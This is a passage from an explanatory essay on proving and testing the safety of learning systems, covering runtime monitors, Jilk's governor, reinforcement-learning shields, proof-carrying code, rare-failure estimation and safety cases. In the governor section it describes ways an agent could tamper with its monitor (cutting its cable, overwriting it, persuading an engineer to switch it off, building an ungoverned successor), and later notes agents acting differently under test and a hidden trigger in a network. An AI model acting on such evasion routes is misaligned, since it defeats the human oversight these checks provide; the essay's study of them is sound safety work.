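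Suppose the check runs ten times a second and the network always proposes to hold its speed, which shortens the gap by 2 metres each time. If the gap is 45 metres, 43 will remain, which is more than the 40 needed to stop, so the check lets the action through. If the gap is 41 metres, 39 would remain, so the check brakes. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 19.5 metres per second, the gap is 39.025 metres and the stopping distance is 38.025 metres. Braking has shortened both distances by the same amount, so the spare metre remains, and the check can keep braking until the car stops. "The gap is at least the stopping distance" is therefore an invariant.

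Let S be the set of states in which that condition holds, s the present state, and p the network's proposal. The theorem is:

for every s in S and every p, the state after the checked action is in S

The network's weights don't appear in the theorem. It covers every proposal that any network could make, so it still holds after a year of learning has changed the weights. For the same reason, it covers a network with a memory or an agent that keeps notes.

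On a wet road the brakes may give only 4 metres per second squared, and the car needs 50 metres to stop. The check still uses 5, so it lets the car come within 40 metres at full speed. The car then brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour. The proof is correct, but it relied on a false premise about the road. A designer could always require 50 metres, which would be enough on this wet road. But on ice that allows braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 200 metres, and a car that always kept 200 metres clear would be almost useless in a town.

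The proof also assumes that the measured gap is accurate. If a second network estimates the gap from camera images and keeps learning, its estimates may get worse, so the guarantee no longer holds after further learning. The check has to get its measurements from something that training doesn't change, such as a simple radar.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security relies heavily on runtime checks, and firewalls are one example. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before a violation. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

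1. The monitor sees only the present run, so the rule must judge each run on its own.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps would have put matters right. The rule must therefore be one that stays broken once it is broken.
3. The monitor has to stop a bad run at some moment, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps.

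A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Rules of the form "the machine never does this" are usually safety properties, so the result excludes few of the rules that a proof of this kind needs. But Schneider also points out that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, "no user waits longer than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

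The car raises the same difficulty, because shutting down the driving program just before an impact doesn't stop the car. The braking check avoids this by applying a stricter rule that it can still enforce, "always leave room to stop". Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, but may forbid harmless behaviour.

Some prohibitions aren't safety properties. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a certain patient is in hospital. Whether the answer "no beds are free" reveals this depends on what the program would have answered if the patient were elsewhere, but the monitor observes only the actual run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file. Deciding what counts as sending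 is harder. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule has to include them all.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back or insert new ones, as well as stop the program. Take the rule that a customer eventually pays for every delivery. A monitor that can only stop the program has to stop it at the delivery, because the customer hasn't paid yet. One that can hold actions back can delay the delivery until the payment arrives and then release both. For a claim that a system will never do something, the ability to insert actions matters mainly because stopping may not be safe. The braking check, for instance, has to insert a command to brake. Ligatti and colleagues also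 found one computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce, the rule that counts everything as a violation, including doing nothing.

### Jilk's governor

Jilk proposed a runtime check for intelligent agents called a "deontological governor", after the term for ethics based on rules about actions instead of their consequences. The governor receives the agent's history and its next proposed action. If the action keeps the history acceptable, the governor passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes an acceptable action, found if necessary by trying each possible action in turn. Jilk expects the governor to be fairly easy to build and verify if a program can decide whether a history is acceptable.

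The governor is the last component before the actuators, so programmers can rewrite everything that comes before it without having to redo its proof. To verify the whole agent, they only have to confirm that the governor is properly installed. But each project would probably need its own governor, and any change to the sensors or motors would mean revising the rules, because the same signals would then have different meanings.

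The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and tampering is much harder to define than speed. A robot could cut the governor's cable, overwrite its program or persuade an engineer to switch it off. Jilk warns that there may be no program that can decide whether an action breaks a rule against all such tampering. Schneider's remedy for software is to prevent the monitored program from writing to the monitor's memory. A verified microkernel such as seL4 can help enforce this isolation. A robot with hands would also need a governor it can't physically reach, and a microkernel wouldn't stop it from persuading an engineer to switch the governor off.

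An agent could also build a successor that has no governor. Jilk proposes requiring every successor to carry the same governor. For a software agent, sending a program to another computer might be enough to create a successor, so the governor would have to check whether each program the agent sends would create one without the governor. No algorithm can do that correctly for every program. The governor could block all programs, but then the agent would be useless as a programmer.

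Finally, a governor enforces only what its rules cover. The braking check would let the car stop on a railway crossing, because its rule covers obstacles ahead and not trains from the side. It might even cause a collision with a train by braking for a fallen branch just beyond the track. Jilk argues that people would need a complete model of the world to write rules that prevent every such harm.

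### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Without protection, it may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them. Researchers in this field call a runtime check a shield, and usually compute it from a model of the agent's surroundings. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state afterwards.

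*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees that a classical shield provides within the assumed model: the agent never reaches a bad state, whatever it has learned, and the shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe. However, the shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state later, which on a slippery floor may be nearly every action.

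Researchers therefore also build shields that allow a small probability of harm. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no such shield can both enforce the limit on harm and leave alone every robot that already obeys it. Suppose a robot starts each day in corridor A or corridor B, with equal chance. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in an accident, and the rule allows accidents on at most half of all days. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors obeys the rule, but a robot that takes it in both has an accident every day. When a robot is about to take the shortcut in A, the shield has no information about what that robot would have done in B. If the shield allows both shortcuts, a robot that takes both will break the rule, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that takes only that shortcut and obeys the rule.

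All these guarantees depend on the model, which builders often have to estimate from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) record how often each action led to each outcome, and use these counts to calculate an interval for every unknown probability that very likely contains the true value. They then design the shield for the worst values within those intervals. They compared it with a shield that uses only the best estimate of each probability, on two versions each of three small simulated tasks, including a form of Pac-Man. With little or moderate data, the simpler shield often missed the required level of safety, whereas the robust one met it.

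Because of this caution, agents behind the robust shield earned lower rewards when there were few samples, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield that met the requirement. The experiments are a weak test of safety because each measurement used only 15 episodes. The guarantee comes instead from the theorem, which holds with the chosen confidence of 95%.

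The system in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to stay as safe as possible and switches to it whenever the main policy proposes something too risky. The paper sets out how the guarantee weakens as the builders know less.

| What the builders have | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The exact probability of every outcome | The risk stays within the limit from the start of training |
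| A model estimated from data | The same, with statistical confidence |
| Only an estimate of the risk, learned from experience | The estimate becomes correct in the long run |

To cover all future time, the system divides the permitted risk among the steps. If the total is 1%, the first step might be allowed at most half of that, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1%. But the total must be greater than zero, so even with exact knowledge this method doesn't prove that the harm will never happen.

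In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross a simulated slippery cliff beside lava. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1% or 0.1% fell in only a few times and soon earned high rewards. An agent without a shield learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend runtime checks from single machines to computing in general. Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the late 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is valid, the program meets the specification, even if a hostile AI wrote both the program and the proof.

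The second part is hardware, such as a graphics processor, that runs only programs with a valid proof. A drone built this way would not fly without one. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest adding rules such as an expiry date, a permitted area of operation, or a steady supply of digital tokens without which the chip stops working. Since an adversary might attack the hardware, they want sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys. They acknowledge that attackers could also trigger these defences on purpose to disable machines.

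AI would search for the proofs, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker, which can be short. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Dividing a proof into parts makes the search much faster. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion candidates, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million.

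Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They value networks for discovering good methods rather than for running them. Once a network has learned a method, another AI could extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. If he is right, people will keep using networks for those tasks and will still have to deal with their risks.

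He also objects to the idea that people could stay safe by building tools instead of agents. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks the tool for the best next action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats. Hardware that runs only proved programs might block the loop, but only if the specification covers what the tool's answers make the robot do.

### What cheaper proofs would change

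In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI that proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems, and they predicted rapid progress. AI has since become much better at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. Writing verified software is a related skill, but people often have to specify precisely what a program should do, whereas a mathematical conjecture is already a precise claim. In Tegmark's 2025 tests, success at writing verified software depended heavily on the programming language.

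If this continues, it will remove much of the labour. An AI that could produce a proof like seL4's overnight, instead of over years, would let developers verify each new version of a program, which would answer one of Jilk's complaints. They could also try several designs and keep the one that is easiest to prove safe.

Making proofs easier to produce would not have helped the car on the wet road, because its proof was already correct and the mistake was in an assumption about the weather. A better prover also can't supply a missing specification. If nobody can say precisely what "kill" or "deceive" means, there is no theorem to prove. Letting the AI write the specification too creates a new risk, because it might choose one that is easy to satisfy. For example, it might prove that the car never hits anything "when braking exceeds 5 metres per second squared", and a hurried reader might not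 notice the condition. Some true claims about large networks may also have no proof short enough for any prover to write down.

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would check a more powerful AI's actions at runtime against a model of the relevant part of the world, and let the AI operate only within proven limits. The programme has yet to show a gatekeeper that works for a general-purpose AI. It has since turned to software and hardware, where specifications are easier to write than models of hospitals or cities, but the cybersecurity benefits ARIA describes are still mostly plans. A separate ARIA grant supported one of the researchers on the robust shields, which have been shown to work, but only in small simulations.

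### What testing adds

A proof about a runtime check relies on premises that it doesn't prove but that people can test. Suppose a manufacturer picks 10,000 braking manoeuvres at random from ordinary driving, and the brakes give a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared in all of them. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%.

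That still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

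The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that later use resembles them. Ten thousand driving tests on the same dry track are closer to one test repeated than to 10,000 independent trials, and they provide almost no evidence about driving in rain. Later use also differs from the trials if an attacker searches for the worst input, or if the system keeps learning, because its weights are then no longer the ones that were tested. An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

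No number of trials can bring the limit down to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues face this problem when they have to decide whether an action can ever lead to a certain outcome, because never seeing the outcome doesn't prove it impossible. A common solution is to assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can happen at all. If that minimum is one in 1,000, the chance of missing a particular possible outcome in 10,000 trials is less than one in 20,000. But this assumes that rarer outcomes don't exist, and they may be the ones that matter for a dangerous machine.

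Testing is most useful when combined with the proof. By the theorem about the car, it hits a stationary obstacle only if some premise fails. If the brake tests represent real driving and the other premises hold, the brakes' failure rate of 0.03% means that at most 0.03% of emergency stops end in a collision, whatever the network has learned. Testing the network directly would give a similar figure only for the version tested. Testing brakes is also much easier than testing a network in every situation where it might make a bad decision.

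### Estimating failures too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a method between testing and proof. It wants to estimate how often a network will do something very rare by analysing its weights and signals instead of waiting for the event. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the center proposed a general principle for such estimates, the "presumption of independence". Under this principle, an analyst treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and then corrects the estimate.

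Goldbach's conjecture shows how persuasive such an estimate can be. The program described earlier opens a safe if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, about one number in 43 is prime. If primes were scattered at random at that rate, an even number of that size would be the sum of two primes in roughly a million billion ways, so the chance of there being none would be extremely small. Larger numbers would have even more ways. The estimate gives excellent reason to think the safe will stay shut. It isn't a proof, because primes aren't random, and some undiscovered pattern could in principle produce an exception.

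In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the center, tested several methods of estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular word piece. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true frequencies were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. One group of methods searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for oversampling them. Another fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal signals and extrapolates from it to the rare output. Both groups did better than random sampling, and the search methods did best.

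Unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, a heuristic estimate can treat the unexplained parts of a network as noise and let the errors cancel out. This makes the method much easier to apply to large networks, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the parts have a hidden connection. Suppose a network takes the forbidden action only when ten conditions hold together, each of which holds for 1% of inputs. An estimate that assumes the conditions are independent would predict the action once in 10²⁰ inputs, but if one hidden trigger sets off all ten, it happens once in a hundred.

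### Safety cases

OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They divide a main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test, a calculation, a proof or an expert's judgement.

For the car, the main claim might be that it causes fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. One branch would contain the theorem about the braking check. Others would contain the brake tests, data about the weather where the car will operate, and an argument that nobody can bypass the check. This structure helps reviewers find gaps, such as there being no branch covering ice.

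A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but people have to judge whether 10,000 brake tests are enough and whether the list of hazards is complete, and they may want the answer to be yes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was less than two years old. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.
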